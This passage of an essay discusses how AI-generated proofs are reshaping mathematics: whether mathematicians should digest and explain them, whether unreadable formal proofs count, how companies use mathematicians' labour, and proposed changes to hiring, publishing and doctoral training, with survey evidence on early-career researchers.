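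The reply that nobody can understand a proof on your behalf gives people a good reason to digest proofs, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to pay them for it. A career digesting proofs is about as exposed to AI as a career solving problems, though perhaps a few years later.

### Losing the skill

Digesting a hard proof takes skill, and mathematicians have acquired much of that skill by struggling with unsolved problems. If the next generation only digests proofs, it won't get this training, and eventually nobody will be good at digesting them either.

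The cases so far fit this argument. Vassilevska Williams, Tsimerman and Moshkovitz had all worked on the problems before AI solved them. Such people know where earlier attempts failed, so they can tell which step of the new proof matters. But the sample is biased, since companies and colleagues turned to people who had worked on the problem.

Alessio Figalli, a Fields medallist at ETH Zurich, is more worried about education than about AI replacing mathematicians. In September he joined 24 other medallists in a declaration warning of problems in how people use AI in mathematics. In an interview that month, ETH Zurich's *No AI will replace mathematicians, but I am concerned about education* (2026), he was asked whether AI would transform mathematics as the microscope had transformed biology. He didn't think so, because a microscope lets researchers see things they couldn't see before and leaves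 the interpretation to them, while AI mainly speeds up the production of results.

His comparison suggests a reason to worry about students, since faster results use up problems they might have practised on, whereas a new microscope would give them more. I think he underrates AI proofs a little here, because the unit distance proof gave people an unexpected link with number theory to interpret.

People can follow the advice to stop racing and still solve problems. Students also do most of their training on problems that somebody has already solved. But with a textbook exercise, they know that there is a solution and that it probably uses the methods in that chapter. With an open problem, they may not even know whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and in the unit distance case, the first hint on the list was which one to look for.

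A supervisor could bring back some of this uncertainty by hiding the answer. Many of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release are obscure enough that a student wouldn't know the outcomes. The student could work on one for six months, then read the AI proof and compare it with their own attempts. They would get both the struggle with the problem and practice in digesting a proof. Struggling with a difficult paper can also teach a lot, as it did for the young Tao when he read Bourgain.

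This wouldn't bring back the hope of finding something first. Hampshire describes discovery as close to a religious experience, and even learning old theory moves him because he is retracing another person's discovery. He compares mathematicians who are only allowed to appraise AI's work to an author who is allowed to comment on books but never write one. Many people might refuse to spend six months on a question whose answer is already in a file.

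Nobody has tested this yet, because a doctorate takes several years and AI proofs have been plentiful for less than a year. The objection is strong if mathematicians only digest proofs, but much weaker if they also keep solving problems for practice and pleasure.

### Why anyone would look for a second proof

Last spring, a 23-year-old amateur named Liam Price used a ChatGPT subscription to solve a 60-year-old problem of Erdős's. Ananyo Bhattacharya, chief science writer at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, was pleased that amateurs could join in but saw a practical problem, because mathematicians get prestige from being first, and grants and students move on to the next unsolved question. In *AI is revolutionising mathematics*, he asks "who sets out to climb the same mountain?" once an AI has reached a result by brute force.

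If he is right, following Manderscheid's advice means doing the work that the first proof has made unrewarding. Bessis made much the same complaint about Math Inc's code, and Thurston had seen people leave foliations for a similar reason.

The simplified 3SUM proof is weaker evidence than it seems that the profession rewards digesting proofs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams were digesting an existing proof, but Anthropic had kept it private, so they published the first proof, along with further results of their own. The profession could therefore reward them for solving the problem.

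The explanation of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof is better evidence against Bhattacharya. The people who wrote the explanation took no payment and didn't want a journal article, so curiosity was apparently enough to motivate them, at least for a conjecture that famous.

Mathematicians have also gone back to theorems that were already proved and found new proofs. They first proved the prime number theorem, which describes roughly how many primes there are up to a given size, in 1896. In the late 1940s, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found proofs that avoided complex analysis, and Selberg won a Fields Medal in 1950 partly for this work. But many people had doubted that such a proof was possible, so Selberg got credit for doing something hard, and whether the new argument explained the theorem any better mattered less.

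A result that took an AI a few hours to prove can take people years to absorb, as the Taipei Times column points out. Volunteers will probably keep digesting the famous results. For most of the others, I think Bhattacharya's objection holds as long as mathematicians reward each other the way they do now, but they could change that.

### Whether a proof nobody understands is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede question whether machines have finished the first proof. They argue that a proof gives you a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle you can check it yourself. For most of history, people could do this because proofs contained ideas that experts could grasp and pass on. An argument that nobody can grasp doesn't give you that kind of reason, so on their view the AI "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis isn't yet a proof.

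This is an objection to talk of a crisis, and it makes the advice to digest more important.

Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, sets out the opposing view by comparing proofs with programs. Around the time Hilbert defined a formal proof, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined what makes a function computable. Today you can train a neural network to beat a grandmaster at chess or to tell cats from dogs. Nobody can look at its numbers and explain how it does this, yet everyone calls it a program. By the same standard, Alpöge's 17 million lines are a proof, since Hilbert's definition doesn't require anyone to understand them.

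But Nesterov doesn't think mathematicians ever followed Hilbert's definition. They boasted that it made their subject completely objective, which he calls "a convenient lie", because as far as he knows nobody has ever submitted an article with proofs written strictly in Hilbert's system. He also recalls that John von Neumann expected programming to be low-skilled work, since turning instructions into machine code is purely mechanical, but it ended up employing many highly skilled people. Mathematicians who said that a proof could "in principle" be formalized were ignoring a similar amount of work, which AI has since started doing for them.

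De Toffoli and Duede's argument about taking people's word for things seems weak to me. If you have the hardware, you can run a checker on the Riemann archive yourself. You would be relying on your computer and on software you hadn't written, but you wouldn't have to trust Alpöge or Anthropic. By contrast, the original human proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and almost everyone who uses the theorem takes it on trust. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians rely on each other like this in practice, so their case has to rest on the Riemann archive's lack of insight.

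Nesterov's comparison with programs also leaves out part of what mathematicians want from a proof. A program that recognises cats only has to identify them correctly, but mathematicians want a proof to show them why a theorem holds as well as establish that it does.

The choice of definition makes little difference to what mathematicians can rely on. Many papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption whatever they call the Lean archive. It seems sensible to treat the hypothesis as verified and ask separately whether anyone will ever understand it, as Brumfiel (2026) did in the NPR report *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*.

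Whether the archive counts as a proof could affect who gets credit. If it doesn't, the first people to explain it could claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis. That would give them the incentive that Bhattacharya thinks is missing, but it would be rather unfair to Alpöge and would start another race. Someone would also have to decide how many people must understand how much of an argument before it counts. Nobody has followed every case in the proof of the four colour theorem either, yet mathematicians have long accepted it.

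### Working for the companies

Abbes and Miller (2026) raise a political objection in *The AI Invasion Has Come for Mathematics*. Writing three days after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, they compared AI companies to an occupying power that takes the low-hanging fruit and has no interest in developing the local economy. They asked whether mathematicians must resign themselves to being "mere advisers to the LLMs and their corporate overlords" (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT).

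On this view, a company decides which problems to work on and when to announce the results. Mathematicians then check the proofs, explain them and find the missing citations, while the company gets the publicity. The company benefits more when mathematicians are more willing to digest its proofs.

The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* makes the point about labour more bluntly. It protests against a Caltech event, due to begin on 30 October, where participants would prompt AI models to solve open research problems. Anthropic and OpenAI were to supply $2 million in AI credits. The letter predicts that mathematicians elsewhere would spend the following weeks and months verifying the output, and calls such work "uncompensated, uncredited, and unacknowledged".

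If a postdoctoral researcher costs a university $100,000 a year, two million dollars would pay for 20 years of reading, compared with the 28 or so that OpenAI's October manuscripts might take. Credits cost the companies less than their face value, so they couldn't simply have swapped credits for salaries. Still, they could easily afford to pay for much of the digesting. Abbes and Miller say that spending even a fraction of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes budget on human mathematicians would have been far more worthy of celebration.

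The best reply is that digesting a proof reduces the companies' control over its ideas. OpenAI can keep its model private, but once somebody has explained a proof in public, anyone can use the ideas, including people who could never afford the model. If mathematicians refused, the companies could hire a few experts to explain the proofs in-house, and everyone else would be worse off. Abbes and Miller don't object to reading the proofs, and they report that specialists had been "digesting this new work with professional interest".

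The critics object to the terms on which mathematicians would explain AI proofs, and I think they have a good case. Mathematicians who explain whatever a company announces are letting it choose what the profession thinks about. Tasmin, in *Mathematicians need to act*, calls this "surrendering in advance". She doesn't object to using AI on conjectures where a field has long been stuck, provided mathematicians decide to do it collectively.

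Individuals can already choose their own questions. Idrissi has been using AI to work through years of notes on topics that looked worth returning to, and sees no reason to let a machine prove a lemma but not the main theorem. A mathematician who works like this is digesting answers to their own questions. But this requires access to a good model. Abbes and Miller note that wealthy universities such as MIT can afford the best licences and poorer ones can't, and they want governments to guarantee fair access. Even that might not be enough, because the models behind the October manuscripts and the 3SUM result weren't on sale to anyone.

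### Whether there is a crisis

In August, Schneier argued in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". That reason for calm became less convincing in September, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Avigad (2026) gave a more durable reason for optimism in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, also in August. He thought the success of automated provers was hiding a broader view of what AI could do for mathematics.

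Juhász accepts that AI is very capable, but argues that mathematicians are confusing their fear for their jobs, which he shares, with the aim of research. He imagines a coachman, threatened by the first cars, who insists that the real goal of travel was always the journey. The aim of research, he argues, is to increase public knowledge and understanding, and AI is helping with that. We would be appalled, he says, if cancer researchers could use AI to find a cure within weeks but preferred to run the experiments themselves because they learn so much from them. He concludes that either mathematicians' problems have no value to the public, in which case it is unclear why anyone should pay for them, or it is wrong to keep AI away from them.

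This is a good argument against its targets, people who want to ban AI from mathematics or reserve certain problems for humans, but a weak one against the advice to digest AI proofs. A cure works on patients who know nothing about it, and some theorems can also be used without being understood, but many are of little use until people understand the method. The new 3SUM algorithm, for example, has no practical use, so the public gets nothing from it unless someone builds on the idea.

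Juhász allows for this when he says the benefit comes from a "checkable, human-readable proof" whose techniques other people can study and generalise. Four weeks later, Alpöge posted a proof that was checkable but not readable. By Juhász's standard, the public won't get the full benefit until somebody has digested it.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University and DeepMind, thinks the alarm depends on a particular idea of progress. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), she calls it the checklist model, in which mathematics advances by proving the items on a list of major problems. On that model, AI is finishing the list and people have reason to despair. She contrasts it with a "generative encounter" model, in which mathematics is open-ended and its direction depends partly on what people want, enjoy and experience. On this second model,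 AI starts a new stage of mathematics, which continues after the listed problems are solved.

Kasirzadeh's distinction explains why the same events look like a catastrophe to some mathematicians and an opportunity to others. It doesn't show that people will write the later chapters. An open-ended subject always has another question, but AI may come up with it too, and Tsimerman expects AI to propose good conjectures within a few years. Kasirzadeh herself says that human purposes shape mathematics "for the time being".

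She doesn't think mathematicians can relax, either. She says that how to educate future mathematicians and how to assign credit and reward are among the questions that urgently need answers. She also mentions the philosopher Logan Graves, who expects mathematicians to become something like priests, and later monks. Like Manderscheid, he sees a future for people who look after mathematical knowledge, but if they live like monks, they probably won't earn a professor's salary.

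## What hiring, publishing and training would have to change

A mathematician who takes Manderscheid's advice today gives up the work their profession rewards most. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to discuss how the profession should adapt. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they accept that producing theorems has been the main measure of achievement for decades and has shaped who gets hired and promoted.

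### How theorems become careers

A mathematical career usually starts with a doctorate, which requires an original contribution, in practice mostly a new theorem. Graduates then take one or more postdocs, which are temporary research jobs of two or three years each, and a minority go on to a permanent post. In the United States, new professors typically have about six years to earn tenure. At each stage, a committee compares candidates, and most of its members work in different specialities from theirs. They can't read all the papers and wouldn't follow many of them, so they rely on publication lists, the reputation of the journals and letters from experts.

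Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT call this system an "ownership culture". The short version of their essay, *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof, 2026), describes mathematicians competing to be first, with the winner getting a lasting claim to the theorem. Others honour the claim by citing the winner, and such claims, listed as publications, lead to jobs and prizes. Someone who later explains the theorem gets much less credit, because papers that use it normally cite the first proof. Even announcing a result can discourage others from working on it. Bessis put what he considers his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide and hoped somebody would develop it, but he now thinks that by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

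Young mathematicians have the least time to spare for digesting AI proofs. Someone on a three-year postdoc often applies for the next job at the start of the third year, so only work from the first two years can help the application. Spending one of those years on an AI proof uses half that time, while a tenured professor can do so without risking a job.

### Publishing rules came first

The earliest of the year's big proposals, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), was mostly about publishing. A working group of 16, convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, released it on 2 June. It grew out of a conference in Leiden the previous September. The group asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, take full responsibility for correctness, and track down the human work behind an AI's output. It wants results to keep appearing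 in peer-reviewed outlets instead of only in press releases, and it wants public research laboratories that don't depend on industry for money.

The declaration had just over 130 signatories at its launch, according to Gizmodo, and 4,445 by 24 November. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, said in his endorsement that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI, The Next Web reported. The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medals, has also endorsed the declaration, as have the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, the Mathlib Initiative and the NSF's new institute for computer-aided reasoning, which Avigad directs.

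The group suggests that professional societies might require "human descriptions of central arguments obtained by automated tools", which would directly encourage digesting. Anyone who submitted an AI proof to a journal would first have to understand its main argument, or find a co-author who did. Endorsing the declaration doesn't commit journals or societies to adopting such a rule. The group notes that many journals already have guidelines on disclosing AI use, but disclosing it is much easier than explaining the proof.

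The rule would also do little for someone who explains another person's proof after publication. The declaration does not recommend that departments hire or promote people for this work. The group even lists credit for the specific authors who discover results among the values it wants to protect. Protecting that credit is a reasonable defence against companies that leave out their sources, but it also protects the system that makes digesting proofs a poor career choice.

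In September, three mathematicians in Germany went further in a draft position paper for their AI.MATH initiative. *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) argues that, with AI, people can publish correct results without any understanding of them. A published result therefore no longer shows, by itself, that the people named on it are competent. Universities that accepted this would have to ask for other evidence, and explaining a difficult proof well is an obvious candidate.

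Alfes and colleagues also want to stop people from leaving others to present and verify their AI results. A company that followed this principle would have to produce a readable account of its proofs, perhaps by paying mathematicians to write one. Universities, journals and companies would all have to act. The three authors call their principles provisional and have asked the community for comments.

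The Royal Society letter from the same month had a wider purpose, and Luckhurst quotes its "extreme concern" about what AI could mean for humanity and civilisation. About 500 more mathematicians endorsed it after the first 42 signed. The meeting on 29 October was more about mathematics itself. About 300 people attended at the society's London headquarters, and at least 700 more joined online. Ben Green, who convened it with his Oxford colleague Jon Keating, opened by saying he saw "the potential for a golden age of mathematics" but warned that much of what mathematicians value was under threat, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026).

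A letter and a conference don't change how anyone gets hired. But the Royal Society funds research fellowships, awards medals and publishes journals, so it could reward people for digesting proofs without waiting for universities to do so.

### Assessing mathematicians, not their lists

By October, the proposals also covered hiring. In *Mathematics of the Future*, dated 5 October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that AI will end the ownership culture, because individual credit for a theorem loses much of its meaning if a model does most of the work. They don't regret this, since competition over credit has caused a lot of conflict.

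They want committees to look for what they call intellectual agency, which covers broad and deep knowledge, understanding, sound judgement, independent vision and the ability to communicate. Committees would learn about these from talks, interviews and long conversations. Recommendation letters would still matter, but they should come from people who know the candidate well. They say committees should "assess mathematicians, not the provenance of their theorems", so a theorem proved with heavy use of AI would count as much as one proved without it.

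Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to spend much of their time interpreting AI results for others. They also propose a "big cleanup" of the existing literature, using AI to find errors, fill gaps and reconcile conventions, and they would count recorded talks and interactive companions as publications. Mathematics departments would have to make most of these changes.

The Harvard group said that turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics is an important contribution, and asked committees to recognise such work explicitly. It suggested that applicants could submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate. It also suggested that departments might accept research statements that leave out future plans, presumably because anyone who reads a plan can now give it to an AI.

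The group's advice on citations could matter more than any of this. The group recommends that a paper using a result cite whichever reference will help the reader most. At present, papers usually cite the first proof instead of an explanation. If authors followed the new advice, the best explanation would get the citations, and committees could reward its author without changing how they count. Authors could start now, although they would need to stop treating citation as a record of who was first.

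### Two candidates for one job

Suppose a department has one permanent post and 300 applicants. One applicant, Ada, has proved five new theorems in two years with a lot of help from AI. Another, Ben, has spent the same two years on a single AI proof that nobody understood. He found its main idea, removed a third of the argument and wrote an account that graduate students can follow.

Under present criteria, each committee member starts by looking through the files, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per file. Ada has five papers, including one in a strong journal. Ben has one long article, which isn't in a strong journal because the theorem wasn't new, and an AI company has the credit for the theorem. His letters praise his clarity, which committee members may read as a polite way of saying that he hasn't proved much. Ada makes the shortlist of five and Ben doesn't.

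The shortlisted candidates then visit and give talks. Ben would probably have done well at this stage, but the committee had already rejected him on the evidence that suited him least.

Under Etingof and Gerovitch's criteria, the committee talks to both candidates at length. It could borrow its questions from *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026), which recommends oral examinations because students have to explain and repair arguments on the spot. The committee could ask each candidate what the main idea of their proof is, which lemma matters most, where they use each assumption, and what goes wrong without it. It could also show the candidates a flawed argument and ask them what is wrong with it.

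Ben easily answers questions about his own proof. If Ada can explain all five theorems, she is the stronger candidate, because she has shown the same understanding over a wider area, and her use of AI does not count against her. If she can explain only one, her other four papers are little evidence of her ability, and Ben is ahead. He could still lose if he knows one proof perfectly and not much else, since Etingof and Gerovitch want breadth as well as depth.

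So their criteria would let people who digest proofs compete, rather than simply favour them. They would also give people like Ada a reason to digest their own results before applying.

An hour's talk and an hour's conversation with each of the 300 applicants would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. The committee would have to make a shortlist from the files first, and Ben could be eliminated at the same point as before. The Harvard group's videos would help. Watching ten minutes from every applicant would take 50 hours, twice as long as the old first round but manageable. An AI could write an applicant's script, though, so the committee would still need to question the shortlisted applicants.

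Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a rival test that would treat the two candidates quite differently. It subtracts everything in a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and credits what is left, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept. Ada might keep credit only for her choice of questions. Ben would lose credit for clear writing if a model could have written as clearly, but keep credit for finding the main idea if a model couldn't have found it.

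Guo's test would stop people from building a career on many easily generated theorems. But its results would change with each new model, so work that deserved credit when Ben started might deserve none by the time he applied. Etingof and Gerovitch avoid this problem by testing what the candidate understands, which doesn't decrease when the models improve.

They do less for people who avoid AI, though they say they respect that choice and their essay has a section on "AI-vegan" mathematicians. Alfes and colleagues insist that nobody should be disadvantaged solely for refusing to use particular systems. But if an AI-assisted theorem counts as much as any other, a candidate who proves one theorem alone competes with Ada's five. Long interviews would reduce that disadvantage but not remove it, particularly if the committee still chooses whom to interview by publication lists.

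### What a doctorate would be for

Etingof and Gerovitch's boldest proposal for training is that a doctoral thesis "need not contain the first proof of anything". Its originality could lie in a method, a question, a connection or a synthesis. A student could then earn a doctorate by digesting an AI proof, provided the thesis contained new ideas. Universities that ask for an "original contribution" might not have to rewrite their regulations, but supervisors and examiners would have to interpret them differently.

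They would also move doctoral study away from early specialisation and fast publication, towards seminars, reading groups and explaining mathematics at a blackboard. Students would still solve problems, but as training rather than professional output. This partly answers the objection that people learn to digest proofs by struggling with problems of their own.

Their other proposal is a small research lab in which students and a faculty member work with AI as a group:

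1. The group meets to discuss a question, and the students take notes.
2. The faculty member gives the notes to an AI and asks for a response.
3. The group studies and checks the response, with different students taking different parts.
4. They write up the resulting ideas in a shared document, and keep revising it with comments from one another, the faculty member and the AI.

Members would judge the lab by how much they had learned as well as by the mathematics they produced. Digesting would be part of the research, because the group would have to work through the AI's last answer before starting the next round. Etingof and Gerovitch think this could work for anyone from school pupils to doctoral students. They could try it themselves, since both help to run PRIMES, MIT's research programme for high-school students.

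A student who writes the new kind of thesis risks graduating with skills that the job market doesn't reward if hiring committees elsewhere still count first proofs. Departments also have reason to hesitate, because their reputations depend partly on the theorems their staff prove. Everyone would be safer if they all changed together, so each may wait for the others.

Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, saw this problem in September. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026), he asks committees to rewrite their job advertisements in the current hiring round to name the activities they expect to stay valuable, and then to give those activities real weight. He thinks small journals and conferences could move first because they can decide quickly. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) raises the same worry on a larger scale, warning that the way mathematical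 institutions work could stall human understanding even while AI becomes superhuman at the subject. He expects mathematicians to avoid this, but only if the academic profession adapts.

### Agreement in November

On 16 November, four mathematicians spoke at MIT about the future of their subject. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, said that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that "for math to be important, it has to have human understanding" (Chu, 2026, *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future*).

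Buckmaster has also raced to publish, rushing out papers with Alpöge in September. He can value understanding and still have good reason to fear that somebody else will publish first. If a professor with his reputation feels that pressure, a panel discussion is unlikely to relieve it for a postdoc.

The Dutch draft plan of 27 November most plainly endorses the work Manderscheid recommends. Brune and van Erven, who chair the group AIM, expect digesting and communicating AI-assisted results to become much more important, and want mathematicians to "give such work higher status". They place the responsibility on people who shape the field through hiring, curricula, editorial boards and funding. Higher status could take many forms, from a prize to a professorship, and only some would come with a salary. The draft was written for a workshop on 4 December and is due to be revised in response to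 the discussion there.

### Evidence on jobs, journals and students

The best data so far are on what young mathematicians intend to do. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October, asking whether their chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down over the previous couple of months. Of the 266 who answered, 186 (69.9%) said it had gone down.

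The 70% figure counts someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% the same as someone who has already resigned, so it doesn't mean that 70% will leave. Brandenberger and colleagues also warn that the survey was informal. It spread through email lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Almost everyone replied before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, and the mood may have worsened since.

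The comments show how the old reward system works now that people use AI. One student avoids AI in order to learn, and sees classmates who use it publish more. Another fears that employers will soon expect dozens of papers from people who don't fully understand them. A third says that publishing partial results has become impossible, since somebody may quickly use AI to settle the whole problem. This also matters for digesting proofs, because partial results are how many people have learned a subject well enough to explain it.

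Some respondents were more hopeful. One expected the pressure to publish to ease once new results became easy to produce, and teaching and exposition to improve. Another suggested that specialising in teaching might bring better job security. But one didn't expect to enjoy a future of mostly digesting proofs, and wondered how departments would then choose whom to hire.

Money also affects who can compete. Of the 181 respondents who said how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62% paid at least partly out of their own pockets. If committees count AI-assisted theorems at full value, they may reward people who can afford better models. One respondent feared that administrators would compare the price of AI use with that of a postdoc grant (the respondent's illustrative figures were $2,000 and $40,000) and choose the cheaper option.

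Etingof and Gerovitch give several reasons to expect mathematics jobs to survive. Students will probably still want human teachers, universities change slowly, and donors have endowed some mathematics posts with money that universities generally can't use for anything else. They also compare mathematicians to a fire department, which a society has to keep trained because it can't train one during a fire. These arguments are sensible, but most of them support teaching posts and a general reserve of expertise. They don't show that a university would pay someone to spend two years on one AI proof.

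The essay *Knowledge Collapse* puts the number of mathematics PhDs lost to cuts in US graduate programmes this year at 200. It gives the figure in passing, in a comparison with the stock-market value of AI companies, and does not attribute the cuts to AI. Fewer doctoral places would still mean fewer people to digest AI proofs.

Some companies already pay for mathematical judgement. In *Mathematics Domain Expert*, an advertisement on jobRxiv, the firm Mercor seeks senior mathematicians to review AI output and write model proofs part-time. The work resembles digesting, but its purpose is to improve AI models, and one advertisement is little evidence about the wider market. The job is also for people who already have the expertise, so it doesn't help a student who needs a job to acquire it.

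In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) told an audience on 13 November that AI-generated content was overwhelming journals and arXiv, the website where mathematicians post papers before publication. One student in the survey said their project had stalled for several weeks because of an AI-generated paper that overlapped with it. The student couldn't understand even the main theorem, and none of the paper's human authors could explain it. Another respondent proposed that journals reject any article whose author can't provide a video lecture on it, which is close to Tao's rule of thumb.

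Theoretical computer scientists have started surveying their whole community on how FOCS, one of the field's two leading conferences, should change now that AI proves theorems better than people. In his 4 December introduction to *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026), Aaronson asked readers to fill in the survey. In computer science, a paper at such a conference counts for roughly as much as one in a good journal, so new rules at FOCS could affect who gets hired.

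The current hiring round will provide better evidence. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) predicts that committees will expect candidates to have contributed to human understanding and to communicate it well, including when the mathematics comes from AI. It jokingly calls this the Hiring Value Theorem and concedes that the prediction needs an empirical test. Departments will provide that test when they make their appointments, which will show what kind of work got people the jobs.
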